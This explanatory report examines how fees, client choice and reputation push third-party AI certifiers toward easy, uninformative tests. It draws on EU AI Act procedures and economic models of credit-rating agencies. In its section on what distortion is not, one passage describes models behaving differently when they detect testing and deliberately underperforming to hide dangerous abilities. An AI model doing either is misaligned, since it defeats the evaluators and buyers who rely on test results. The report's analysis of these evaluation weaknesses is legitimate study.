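# How incentives distort the testing done by third-party AI certifiers

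## What AI certifiers do and what a test result can tell

A third-party AI certifier is an outside body that evaluates an AI system, or the company behind it, and issues a certificate, a rating or a published opinion. Buyers, insurers, courts and governments rely on these judgments when they cannot examine the system themselves. The company being evaluated often chooses and pays the certifier. Credit-rating agencies and financial auditors have long worked under the same arrangement, which has long worried economists.

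No certifier has enough staff time, computing, access and skill to test everything, so each has to choose which tests to run. Some tests would probably expose a serious flaw if the system had one, while almost any system, flawed or not, would pass others. A certifier whose income depends on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates has a reason to spend its effort on the second kind. A shift of effort toward those tests is called distortion when the certifier's incentives cause it. There is little direct evidence of distortion among AI certifiers, and the concern rests mostly on economic models and the record of other industries.

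### The parties, and one certification from start to finish

Every certification involves a client, the company whose system the certifier evaluates, and a wider group who rely on the result without having taken part. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls this group the audience. It also distinguishes the assessor, who examines the system, from the certifier, who grants the certificate, though one body can do both. The audience for AI certificates includes corporate buyers, regulators and insurers, for whom the company AIUC has written its own standard, AIUC-1.

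An overseer, called an accreditation body, usually checks that a certifier is competent. The British Standards Institution (BSI), a large certification body, has three for one of its AI services. Its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* lists accreditations from the American, Dutch and British bodies. Certifiers also set rules for themselves. BSI, for example, will not sell consultancy and certification to the same client where the two might conflict. This rule addresses the conflict from selling advice, but not any conflict from charging for the certificate itself.

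*Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act sets out one certification procedure step by step. The client chooses a certifier (the Act's term is "notified body") and applies to it. The client must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another certifier, so it cannot apply to two at once and keep the more favorable result. Under BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), the client pays an application fee up front and does not get it back if the application fails.

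The certifier first reads the client's technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It may then ask for more evidence or more tests. It must run its own tests only if the client's tests do not satisfy it. It can get full access to the training and testing data if its task requires that. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, after it has exhausted every other reasonable means and found them insufficient.

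So much depends on when the certifier judges that it has enough evidence. Two certifiers could both follow this procedure fully and lawfully issue the same certificate, even if one went no further than the client's test reports and the other spent weeks on its own experiments.

If the system conforms, the certificate gives the client's name, the conclusions, any conditions on its validity and the data that identify the system. If it does not, the certifier must refuse and give the client detailed reasons. After issuing a certificate, the certifier carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. The client must report changes that could affect compliance, and the same certifier decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

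Where no such law applies, the contract settles most of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI models as of December 2025. It found mostly custom, confidential contracts that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information.

### What a client can buy in late 2026

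AI certifiers offer very different services, and Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* warns that they are not interchangeable.

A management-system certificate concerns the organisation. The main one for AI certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company governs its AI work, including who is responsible, how it reviews risks and what it records. An auditor can grant the certificate without testing any model. Assessment under the AI Act covers more than the organisation. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, presentation slides by BSI (2026) list an assessment of the quality management system, a review of technical documentation, and verification of models and datasets.

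Product and performance assessments come closer to the thing the buyer will use. BSI announced three schemes on October 14, 2026, and they show how much the word "assessment" can cover:

- The biometric scheme covers systems such as remote face identification and emotion recognition. It follows the Annex VII procedure, and BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes the work as evaluating documentation, the quality management system and supporting evidence.
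- The language-model scheme tests a finished application, such as a chatbot or a summarising tool, together with the client's own data, prompts and guardrails. The tests can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The client receives an evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses.
- The risk-management scheme examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one product, using a framework from the US standards institute NIST and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. BSI aims it at products outside mandatory assessment. A successful client gets a certificate, a technical report and the right to a BSI "Mark of Trust".

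Germany's TÜV testing organisations plan to offer a similar range of certificates from 2027, according to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*. One covers basic quality and safety in lower-risk systems. For another, they use documents and site visits to judge how a provider limits the risks of a particular use. A third adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system handles unexpected inputs.

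Conformity assessment under the AI Act is the only one of these services that can be a legal condition of sale. However, under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's text as it stood before this year's amendments, providers assess themselves, without an outside body, for most of the "high-risk" uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied the official standards. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product.

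None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, and describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. BSI is accredited for biometric AI but, as of October, had not been designated a notified body, so its biometric scheme prepares clients for the assessment but cannot yet provide the formal certificate. The German firm DEKRA is in the same position.

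Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, usually publish findings and opinions instead of granting a certificate. METR, a non-profit, studies what models can do on their own over long tasks, and Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of both organisations, found that most evaluators of frontier models could only query the model as an ordinary user would, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought a few evaluators inside the company. The evaluations concentrated on what models can do and tend to do, and paid little attention to how the developer manages risk. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples of even the lowest level. Some legislators want to add another kind of certifier, the independent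 verification organization, which would work under a government licence.

### Why the buyer sees only the pass

A buyer can learn some things about an AI system by using it, but other properties emerge only over many observations. For example, a single employer sees too few cases to tell whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, though an organised outsider could collect enough. Cihon and colleagues call properties that emerge only this way credence attributes. They distinguish these from Potemkin attributes, such as the extent of a system's testing, which no outsider can observe without inside information.

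That classification raises a problem for certification itself. Buyers rely on a certifier because they cannot see how well the developer tested its system, but they cannot see how well the certifier tested it either. A buyer who could judge whether the certifier had chosen rigorous tests and run them skillfully enough would have little need for the certificate.

Demand for the seal is still high. In a FocalData survey cited by BSI, 67 percent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. In a poll of 1,009 people in Germany for TÜV, 55 percent trusted independent testing organisations most to check the safety of AI, and 6 percent trusted the manufacturers. Both sponsors sell certification. The answers also concern the idea of an outside check, and don't show whether the people who want one would look into what it involved.

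Buyers need some expertise to check what a certificate means. BSI's web page for the biometric scheme offers "Accredited CE certification for high-risk biometric AI systems", and a buyer would need to know that accreditation is a finding that the certifier is competent, and that issuing certificates that count under the Act requires a separate government permission, called designation. Buyers can tell even less from a performance test result, because "passed" could refer to five hundred routine questions about the client's products or to a month of determined attempts to make the chatbot leak customer data. The client may have a long report that shows which test was done, while the buyer may see only the logo.

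Some schemes disclose more than others. Annex VII requires the certificate and its annexes to contain all the information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity. Disclosure is looser among frontier developers. The system cards they publish alongside new models often omit outside evaluators' methods and sometimes the evaluators' names.

### Informative tests and easy tests

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the share of sound systems that pass the test, and *f* the share of flawed systems that pass it, where "flawed" means having the particular flaw that the test is supposed to find. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives the odds that a system is sound once it has passed:

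$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{s}{f}$$

A pass multiplies the buyer's earlier odds by *s/f*, and nothing else about the test affects them. In an informative test, sound systems pass much more often than flawed ones, so *s* is well above *f*. Sound and flawed systems both usually pass an easy test, so *s* and *f* are high and close together, the ratio is near 1, and a pass barely changes the buyer's odds.

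Suppose that 20 of every 100 systems that come to a certifier have a serious flaw. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Sound systems that pass (*s*) | Flawed systems that pass (*f*) | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 93% | 19% | 47% |
| Informative | 90% | 15% | 4% | 68% |
| Nearly impossible | 6% | 5% | 17% | 20% |

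A pass on the easy test lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to 19, while a pass on the informative test lowers it to 4 percent. A fail on the easy test is rare but worth taking seriously. The last row shows that difficulty is a poor guide to how informative a test is, since a test that almost every system fails gives the buyer as little information as one that almost every system passes.

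A long list of passes on easy tests can look thorough and still give less information than one good test. If a system passed ten easy tests with these pass rates, the chance that it has a flaw would fall to about 13 percent, but only if the results were independent. Similar tests tend to pass the same flawed systems, so the actual reduction would probably be smaller.

Both labels also depend on which flaw is in question. A toxicity test may separate polite chatbots from abusive ones very well but be easy to pass for a chatbot that leaks customer data. The same arithmetic applies to a document review, where *f* is the share of flawed systems whose paperwork is in order.

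The easy test in the example has a clear commercial advantage. The certifier that uses it turns away 3 out of 100 clients, while the certifier with the informative test turns away 25, including 8 that have sound systems and good reason to complain.

### What distortion is not

A false pass is a certificate given to a system that has the flaw the evaluation was meant to find. Four things other than distortion can cause a false pass, and they are easy to mistake for distortion.

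One is training to the test. A developer may train a model on the questions that will later be used to test it, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into its training text. Brundage and colleagues list this contamination among the weaknesses of assessments built on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Flawed systems that were trained on the answers begin to pass, so *f* rises towards *s* and an informative test becomes an easy one, even though the certifier has done nothing. It is distortion if the certifier knows that the questions have leaked and keeps using them because its clients like to pass.

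Even a certifier with perfect incentives can miss a flaw because of how the model behaves during testing. The model may act more carefully when there are signs that it is being tested, or it may deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to become more likely as models grow more capable.

Fabrication is easier to distinguish from distortion, at least in principle. A certifier that reports tests it never ran, or reports a fail as a pass, is committing fraud. Under distortion, every result in the report can be true, and the fault lies in the choice of tests. A certifier that runs a good test and then softens or withholds what it found falls somewhere between the two.

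Testing can also be weak because certifiers honestly lack skill, method or time, and this cause is the hardest to separate from distortion. Such gaps are common in the field, and a certifier may run easy tests because it knows no better ones. Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, and how much it finds depends on the testers' skill. TÜV SÜD, announcing a partnership with a testing company, said that few established procedures yet exist for turning AI test results into usable evidence for conformity assessment. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported that a government-backed consortium in Britain still had to write a skills framework and a code of ethics for the profession when it started work in June.

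Comparing the tests a certifier runs with those it would run under different incentives helps separate distortion from a lack of skill or money. The comparison changes only who chooses the certifier and what it gains or loses by its verdict, while its staff, budget and access and the system being tested stay the same. Any difference in the tests is distortion, and if there is none, the problem was a lack of skill or money. The comparison is less clean in practice because skill and money partly depend on incentives. A certifier that earns nothing extra by finding flaws has little reason to hire people who are good at finding them.

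## Why a certifier paid by its client may test too little

Evaluation effort costs a certifier money, and neither the client nor the buyer can see how much effort went into a certificate. That is enough to make even an honest certifier with no wish to please anyone test too little. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where one side pays for work whose quality it cannot observe and the other bears the cost of doing it well. The problem is easiest to see if we treat effort as a single quantity that affects how reliable a verdict is, and leave aside for now the choice of which tests to run.

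The theory comes from credit ratings, where an agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) works out how to pay a rater whose effort nobody can see. Its results are theorems about a simplified bond market, so they apply to AI certifiers only by analogy.

### A rater whose effort nobody can see

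A firm wants investors to put one unit of money into a project that returns *y* units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A good project succeeds with probability *p<sub>g</sub>* and a bad one with a lower probability *p<sub>b</sub>*, and only good projects are worth funding. Nobody, including the firm, knows whether this project is good, but everyone agrees that it is good with probability γ.

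The rater can investigate. It ends up with a signal, high or low, that matches the project's true quality with probability 1/2 + *e*, where *e* is its effort and lies between 0 and 1/2. In the notation used earlier for pass rates, *s* is 1/2 + *e* and *f* is 1/2 − *e*, so a high rating multiplies the odds that the project is good by

$$\frac{s}{f}=\frac{1/2+e}{1/2-e}$$

With no effort, this ratio is 1 and the rating is no better than a coin toss. At *e* = 0.4, the ratio is 9. The cost of effort rises ever more steeply, so the rater never reaches certainty. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh also assume that nobody can fine the rater, so at worst it earns nothing. At first, they also assume that it reports its signal truthfully.

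If a client pays a certifier a flat fee in advance, in a deal that will never be repeated, the certifier's profit is the fee minus the cost of its effort. Since the fee is the same whatever the certifier does, it earns the most by making no effort, however large the fee.

To get any work out of the rater, its pay has to depend on something that its effort influences. Outsiders can observe three outcomes: a high rating followed by success, a high rating followed by failure, and a low rating, after which the project goes unfunded and nobody learns how it would have done. The best contract puts all the pay on the outcome whose probability rises most, in proportion, when the rater works a little harder. A high rating followed by failure is never that outcome. Choosing between the other two comes down to whether *p<sub>g</sub>*γ² is larger or smaller than *p<sub>b</sub>*(1 − γ)², which gives a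 cutoff:

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{p_g/p_b}}$$

If good projects succeed 90 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent, the square root of the ratio of these rates is 1.5 and the cutoff is 0.4. Above the cutoff, the rater should earn a fee only if it gives a high rating and the project then succeeds. Below the cutoff, it should earn a fee only for a low rating, which no later event will test.

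The formulas in the paper show why, using the same success rates and two invented values of γ:

| Outcome | γ = 0.8, no effort | γ = 0.8, *e* = 0.4 | γ = 0.2, no effort | γ = 0.2, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating, then success | 40% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| High rating, then failure | 10% | 8% | 25% | 7% |
| Low rating | 50% | 26% | 50% | 74% |

When most projects are good, a careful rater gives fewer low ratings than one that decides by coin toss, so a fee for low ratings would reward the rater that tosses a coin. The careful rater would earn more from the fee only when most projects are bad, because it would then give more low ratings.

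The analysis so far has assumed that the rater reports honestly. If it can misreport, a contract that pays only for confirmed high ratings no longer gives it a reason to test. At γ = 0.8, a rater that does no work and rates every project high collects its fee whenever the project succeeds, which is 80 percent of the time. A careful, honest rater collects only 66 percent of the time and has costs to cover. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that the contract must then pay for low ratings as well, though still never for a high rating followed by failure. In this example, the fee for a low rating would have to exceed 55 percent of the fee for a confirmed high one, or rating every project high without testing would still be more profitable. A client that pays its own certifier would therefore have to agree in advance to pay a substantial fee for a refusal.

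Even under the best contract, the rater puts in less effort than everyone would choose if effort were visible. Extra care makes the rating more reliable, which lowers the interest rate investors charge the firm, but the rater cannot raise its fee for care that nobody sees. A fee large enough to induce the ideal effort would leave the firm with a loss. Until effort reaches that ideal level, the more the rater earns under the best contract, the harder it works. Making the rater invest its own money in the project would also solve the problem, but raters cover trillions of dollars of securities a year and could not afford it.

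### Who orders the rating

The most a firm will pay for a rating depends on what it would earn without one. With the same success rates, suppose a successful project returns 1.8 times the investment. At γ = 0.8, investors will fund the average project unrated, and the firm expects a profit of 0.44 per unit invested. A free, perfect rating would screen out the bad projects and raise the expected total to 0.496, so the firm would pay at most about 0.06 for a rating. At γ = 0.3, investors will not fund an unrated project, so the firm earns nothing without a rating, and a perfect one would be worth 0.19.

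Kashyap and Kovrijnykh prove the general version. If the average project could get funding without a rating, a rater working for the firm puts in less effort than one working for a planner, an imaginary official who orders ratings to maximise the total gain. Effort is the same whoever orders the rating if the average project could not get funding without one.

When investors order the rating, the rater's effort falls between those two levels. Having investors pay therefore makes ratings more accurate in good times, but it doesn't always raise total gains, because investors order too many ratings. If all investors were funding projects without ratings, one of them could secretly buy a cheap rating and back a project only if the rating was high, leaving the others with the bad projects. Unrated funding therefore can't last, even when a project is so likely to be good that any rating is a waste.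 In the model, having investors pay raises total gains when γ is in a middle range and lowers them when γ is very high.

Charging investors also works only if those who don't pay can't see the rating. Otherwise each investor waits for another to buy it, and nobody does. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh note that American rating agencies mostly charged investors until the mid-1970s, and that the practice arguably ended because photocopiers made ratings easy to share.

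Competition among raters gives the firm's preference more weight. If several raters post fees and the firm picks one, they compete to offer the contract that leaves the firm the most profit. This contract is cheaper than the one a single rater would offer, and the rater puts in less effort. Effort does not fall to zero, since the firm still gains from a somewhat informative rating. Effort falls because raters compete for the firm's business. If a planner always chose the most accurate rater, no rater would have a reason to undercut the others. Becker and Milbourn's study of the rating agency Fitch's growth is consistent with this result, but it concerns bonds.

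Two extensions of the model are relevant to young technologies. In the first, a new kind of project costs more to evaluate than anyone expected when they set the fees. If the rater can misreport, its best response is to stop investigating altogether and, where γ is above the cutoff, to rate everything high. In the second, everyone foresees the extra cost and fees adjust, but the rater's effort still falls.

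The other extension adds a second round of rating. The best way to get a careful first rating is to reward the rater when it gives a project high ratings in both rounds and the project succeeds both times. Rewarding the rater for downgrading a project after a failure weakens that incentive, because it pays the rater for having been wrong the first time. The best contract compromises by keeping this reward small, so the rater looks less carefully the second time and is slow to admit mistakes. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh stress that this delay occurs even under the best available contract, so slow corrections alone do not prove that a contract is badly designed.

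The model assumes that the firm has no private knowledge of its project and cannot collect several ratings and hide the bad ones. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh derive the result on competition for a single round and do not extend it to a market that runs for years. In the model, an idle rater is as likely to condemn a good project as to praise a bad one. At γ = 0.8 it gives high ratings half the time, while a careful rater gives them 74 percent of the time. An idle rater can give more high ratings than a careful one if effort matters more for catching bad projects than for recognising good ones. The basic model therefore explains why verdicts are unreliable, but it needs some addition to explain why they are generous.

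### Certifier shopping

One reason certifiers give generous verdicts is that clients can choose among them. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model a rater that gets evidence of known accuracy without effort. The rater posts a fee, forms a view and shows the firm a proposed rating. The firm pays only if it decides to buy the rating. No firm buys a bad rating, so the rater earns nothing by giving one.

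In the model, the rater lies whenever the fee is larger than the business it can expect to lose if investors find out. Even if the rater is honest, the firm may withhold the result. Some investors understand this and discount the ratings they see. Others, whom Bolton and colleagues call trusting, take a published rating at face value and infer nothing from a missing one.

With two raters, the firm has more ratings to choose from. If one rating is good and the other bad, the firm publishes the good one, and the trusting investors never hear of the other. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest raters can therefore leave the market worse off than one honest rater, even though two ratings contain more information. This holds only if enough investors are trusting. Two honest raters are still better than one that lies, and a market in which raters lie is worse than one with no raters.

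In the earlier example, 15 percent of flawed systems passed the informative test, and a pass left a 4 percent chance of a flaw. If a client can try two certifiers that use this test and show only a pass, 28 percent of flawed systems will get a certificate, and the chance that a certified system is flawed rises to about 7 percent. With five certifiers, that chance is 12 percent. This happens even though every certifier runs a good test and reports the result truthfully. The figures assume that certifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same questions, a client would gain much less by trying several certifiers.

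Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) focus on disagreement among raters. In their account, every rater gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and again the issuer publishes the one it likes. Forecasts for a simple asset nearly coincide, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. Forecasts for more complex assets differ more, so the highest one tends to overstate the value by more. If two forecasts are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, the higher one is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only in the years before the financial crisis, when securities had become much harder to value, even though issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s.

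Shopping for ratings matters less when the audience allows for it. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe a model by Francesco Sangiorgi and Chester Spatt in which investors are fully rational but cannot tell whether a firm asked for one rating or asked for two and hid the first. Published ratings are biased in this model too, and firms buy too many of them, but prices are right on average because investors correct for the bias. A company choosing a chatbot by the seal on its website is probably more like an investor who takes ratings at face value.

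A payment scheme that weakens one of these mechanisms can strengthen another. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, paying the rater in advance, whatever the verdict, removes its reason to lie. They point out, though, that if the rater could choose its accuracy after being paid, it would choose the minimum, and firms would have no reason to hire it. A flat fee creates the same problem. Advance payment does less harm if accuracy comes mainly from methods the rater built beforehand. An AI certifier with a large library of automated tests might therefore stay fairly accurate on a flat fee, while one that relies on weeks of skilled probing for each client would save more by testing less.

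### Can reputation keep a certifier careful?

Credit raters answer these concerns by arguing that careless work would ruin them. Clients pay for a certificate because other people trust it, so a certifier known to pass anything would have nothing to sell, even to clients who want an easy pass. The fee from any one client is also small compared with all the fees the certifier hopes to earn later.

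The reply is strong because it answers the flat-fee result. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that a rater will work for flat fees paid in advance if it expects to stay in business and its future fees depend on how well its past ratings turned out. They treat the outcome-based pay in their one-period model as a stand-in for this kind of reputation. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, go further and argue that reputation ensures sound ratings in equilibrium even when issuers pay. They blame bad ratings more on regulators' reliance on ratings, though they accept that some distortion will remain because whoever buys a rating does not have to reveal it. Losing its reputation can destroy a careless firm, as Bolton and colleagues illustrate with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

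Whether the threat is large enough depends on a comparison that a certifier could make on the back of an envelope. Suppose that it has found a serious flaw. If it refuses the certificate, it loses the client for good, and with it a share *w* of all its future profit. If it passes the system, there is a chance *x* that the flaw comes to light, that people blame the certifier and that its business ends. Let *D* be the value today of one dollar at the date when that would happen. Then a false pass is the more profitable choice when

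$$xD<w$$

With fifty equal clients, *w* is 2 percent, and the certifier should refuse unless exposure is very unlikely. Bolton and colleagues cite a US regulator's finding that 12 arrangers brought in 80 percent of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals, which makes the average *w* nearly 7 percent. If a flaw causes visible harm one time in five and investigators trace half of those cases to a certifier's mistake, *x* is 10 percent. If exposure is immediate, refusing is more profitable. If it takes five years and the certifier discounts the future at 10 percent a year, *xD* falls to 6.2 percent and the false pass becomes slightly more profitable. Apart from the share of mortgage business, these numbers are invented, but they show that when a certifier has a few large clients and failures are rare, late or hard to trace, concern for its reputation can stop being enough to keep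 it honest.

A certifier that skips a test takes less risk than one that runs it and hides the result, because it can truthfully say that it found nothing. It also saves the cost of the test. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the credit rating agency lied, an assumption they call somewhat extreme.

The value of a good reputation also changes over time. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the raters' defence that concern for their reputation keeps them honest, and finds that it holds only under certain conditions. In its model, a rater may build a reputation through accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones, and the temptation grows with the share of its business that comes from complex products. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro) ties the value of a reputation to conditions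 that change with the economy, including fee income, the frequency of defaults and competition for analysts. In a boom, few borrowers default, so few bad ratings come to light, and new ratings bring in the most money.

Reputation is also a weaker check on certifiers in a new line of business, because they have no record there to lose. A scandal might still damage a certifier's older work, which is a real deterrent for a body such as BSI that has a large certification business outside AI. A start-up that certifies only AI has less to lose today, although it may have more to gain from a good reputation later.

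Clients learn how strict a certifier is from their first engagement and can tell each other, while buyers and regulators may learn it slowly, if at all. A certifier can therefore be known as lenient among its clients while the people who read its certificates still consider it rigorous.

### From bonds to AI systems

The terms of the rating models have counterparts in AI certification, some closer than others.

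| In the rating models | In AI certification | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A project that is good with probability γ | A system that is sound or flawed | Systems have many possible flaws, of differing severity, and nobody knows γ |
| The rater's effort, *e* | Evaluation effort | The client can limit it by withholding access |
| A low rating, after which investors keep their money | Refusal of a certificate | The client can often sell the system anyway |
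| The project's success or failure | The system's record in use | Flaws have no due date, and updates change the system |
| Funding without a rating | Sale without a certificate | The law forbids it for some uses |
| Investors pay | Buyers or insurers pay | Anyone can look at a public seal without paying |
| Publishing only the good rating | Certifier shopping | Some rules forbid applying to two certifiers at once |

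Any scheme that rewards certifiers for accuracy has to compare their findings with the system's later record, and that record is the least reliable part of the scheme. It is easy to tell whether a borrower has paid on time, but an unfair hiring tool may never produce an event that anyone notices. When a chatbot leaks customer data, the cause may be the way the buyer set it up. By then the developer may also have replaced the version that the certifier examined.

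Refusals, however, could be easier to check than low ratings in the bond market. If a project goes unfunded, there is no outcome to compare with its rating, but an AI system that was refused a voluntary certificate may still go on sale, and its later failures would support the certifier's decision. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cover a similar case, in which investors fund projects even after a low rating. If the projects seemed unlikely to succeed before they were rated, the best contract then pays for a low rating followed by failure. Applying this to AI would require someone to track refusals, which clients and certifiers usually have no reason to publicise.

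Most AI certificates are voluntary, so the client is like a firm in the model that can raise money without a rating. If buyers would take the system uncertified, the client will not pay much for a thorough evaluation. A legal requirement removes that option, so the model implies that it should raise both the fee and the certifier's effort. But it also makes the certificate valuable as a licence, whatever it reveals about the system, and Cole and Cooley blame this kind of official reliance for bad ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite another model, by Opp, Opp and Harris, in which rules tied to ratings lead raters to give more high ratings, while the ratings may become more or less informative. Theory alone doesn't settle whether mandatory AI certification would make certifiers more careful.

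The usual fees also don't match either model exactly. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, the rater's income depends on a pass, whereas BSI keeps its application fee whether or not the client passes. Later work, such as periodic audits and certifying the client's next product, may still depend on a pass. The EU bans applying to two certifiers at once, which blocks the most direct form of shopping, but a client can still ask several certifiers how they work before applying to one.

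AI developers also usually know far more about their systems than an outsider does, including which internal tests went badly. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh discuss private knowledge only in special cases. If a firm knows the quality of its project perfectly but has no money of its own to invest, good and bad firms behave alike and the results still hold. If the firm has only partial knowledge, the analysis becomes much harder. A developer that suspects a particular flaw could also steer the certifier away from it by limiting access or narrowing the scope of the contract. These models don't capture that behavior.

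The models also assume, oddly, that a rater that makes no effort decides by tossing a coin. It therefore turns away half of the good projects, and their owners would soon complain. A certifier that wanted to save effort is unlikely to do this, because it could keep its clients happy by reading the paperwork, running a few easy tests and certifying nearly everyone. Those certificates would be hardly more informative than the coin toss.

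## Why effort moves to tests that are easy to pass

A certifier can spend its whole budget on an evaluation and still learn almost nothing, because it may put most of that budget into tests that nearly every system passes. This can happen even when the contract fixes the staff time and computing, so that the certifier saves nothing by working less. Economists explained this pattern long before anyone certified AI, using models of workplaces, courts and labour markets, and one of the best-documented real cases concerns a dam.

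### Visible and hidden work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their best-known example, a school can pay teachers for their pupils' scores in basic skills, but it can't easily measure whether the pupils have become more curious. A bonus for scores can make teachers work harder and still make the education worse, because it draws their limited time and attention away from everything the scores leave out.

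A certifier's clients can see and reward a report that arrives on time, a long list of completed tests and, above all, a certificate. Open-ended testing for unexpected failures gives clients little to see unless it finds a failure, and they often prefer that it doesn't.

A small invented example shows how the reward divides a fixed budget. A certifier has 100 hours. Each hour of visible work brings in *r* of future income. Probing brings in nothing, but the staff take pride in it, and *b* hours of probing are worth 16√*b* to them. The certifier does best when the last hour of each kind of work is worth the same, which happens at

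$$b=\frac{64}{r^2}$$

When the client doubles the reward *r* from 1 to 2, the staff cut the time they spend probing from 64 hours to 16. They still work 100 hours in total, and the client gets a longer list of completed tests.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should sometimes weaken the reward for the task it can measure. In their model, a flat wage is the best contract if the task the employer can't measure is essential and each hour spent on one task is taken from the other. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, a rater on a flat fee makes no effort. The results differ because Kashyap and Kovrijnykh assume the rater would always rather avoid effort, while Holmström and Milgrom allow for workers who will do a certain amount without a bonus. A flat fee therefore protects probing only at a certifier whose staff already want to do it.

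Routine testing and probing don't always compete. An odd result in a routine automated test may show staff where to probe, and then a reward for routine testing also encourages probing. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for this too. The harm arises when the same people do both kinds of work and neither makes the other easier.

### Two tests compared

Clients reward certifiers most directly for a pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of the systems submitted to a certifier have a certain flaw, and that the certifier has two tests for it. Each client pays a fee of 100 whatever the result, and a client whose system passes brings future business worth another 50.

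| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems that pass | 99% | 95% |
| Flawed systems that pass | 90% | 30% |
| Cost of the test | 10 | 40 |
| All systems that pass | 96.3% | 75.5% |
| Flawed share of the systems that pass | 28.0% | 11.9% |
| Certifier's expected profit | 138.15 | 97.75 |

The last row shows the certifier's earnings, which are the fee plus 50 times the overall pass rate, minus the cost of the test. For the hard test, that is 100 + 37.75 − 40 = 97.75. The hard test yields about eleven times as many bits of information, but the certifier earns 40.40 less by using it.

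Of that gap, 30 comes from the cost of the test and 10.40 from the certifier's wish to pass the client. The 10.40 is 50 times the 20.8-percentage-point difference in pass rates. It consists of 9.00 in business from clients whose flawed systems the hard test would have caught and 1.40 from clients whose sound systems it would have failed by mistake.

A certifier that gained nothing from a pass would still prefer the easy test because it costs 30 less, just as a rater does too little work when no one can observe its effort. Requiring the certifier to spend a fixed budget of 40 removes this motive, but it can still choose between one hard test and four easy ones. If the four easy tests all miss the same flawed systems, they catch no more than one would, and the certifier earns 10.40 more than with the hard test. If their results are independent, they catch more flaws, and the flawed share among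 passing systems falls to 22.6 percent. The certifier still earns 5.71 more than with the hard test, and its report lists four tests instead of one.

In this example, removing either motive alone would not change the certifier's choice. If a government grant paid the extra 30 for the hard test, the certifier would still prefer the easy one by 10.40. If the client had no future business to offer, the certifier would still prefer the easy test because it is cheaper. A large enough penalty for false passes could make the certifier choose the hard test.

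How much each motive matters depends on the client. The certifier's wish for the client to pass outweighs the cost saving once the client's future business is worth more than about 144, which is plausible for a developer that releases several products a year. The example also assumes that clients pay the same fee for both tests. Clients might pay more for the hard test if buyers valued it enough and knew which test the certifier had used, but the fee would have to rise by 40.40 before the certifier preferred the hard test.

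### How weak a credible test can be

A certificate is worth nothing to a client if nobody believes it, so the certifier can't weaken its tests without limit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much someone can influence a decision by choosing the test, even if they report every result truthfully. Its example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and chooses how to investigate, but must report whatever the investigation finds. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

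If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30 percent. A prosecutor who wants more convictions does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, half of them innocent. The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works but still convicts, because an incriminating result makes guilt just likely enough to justify conviction.

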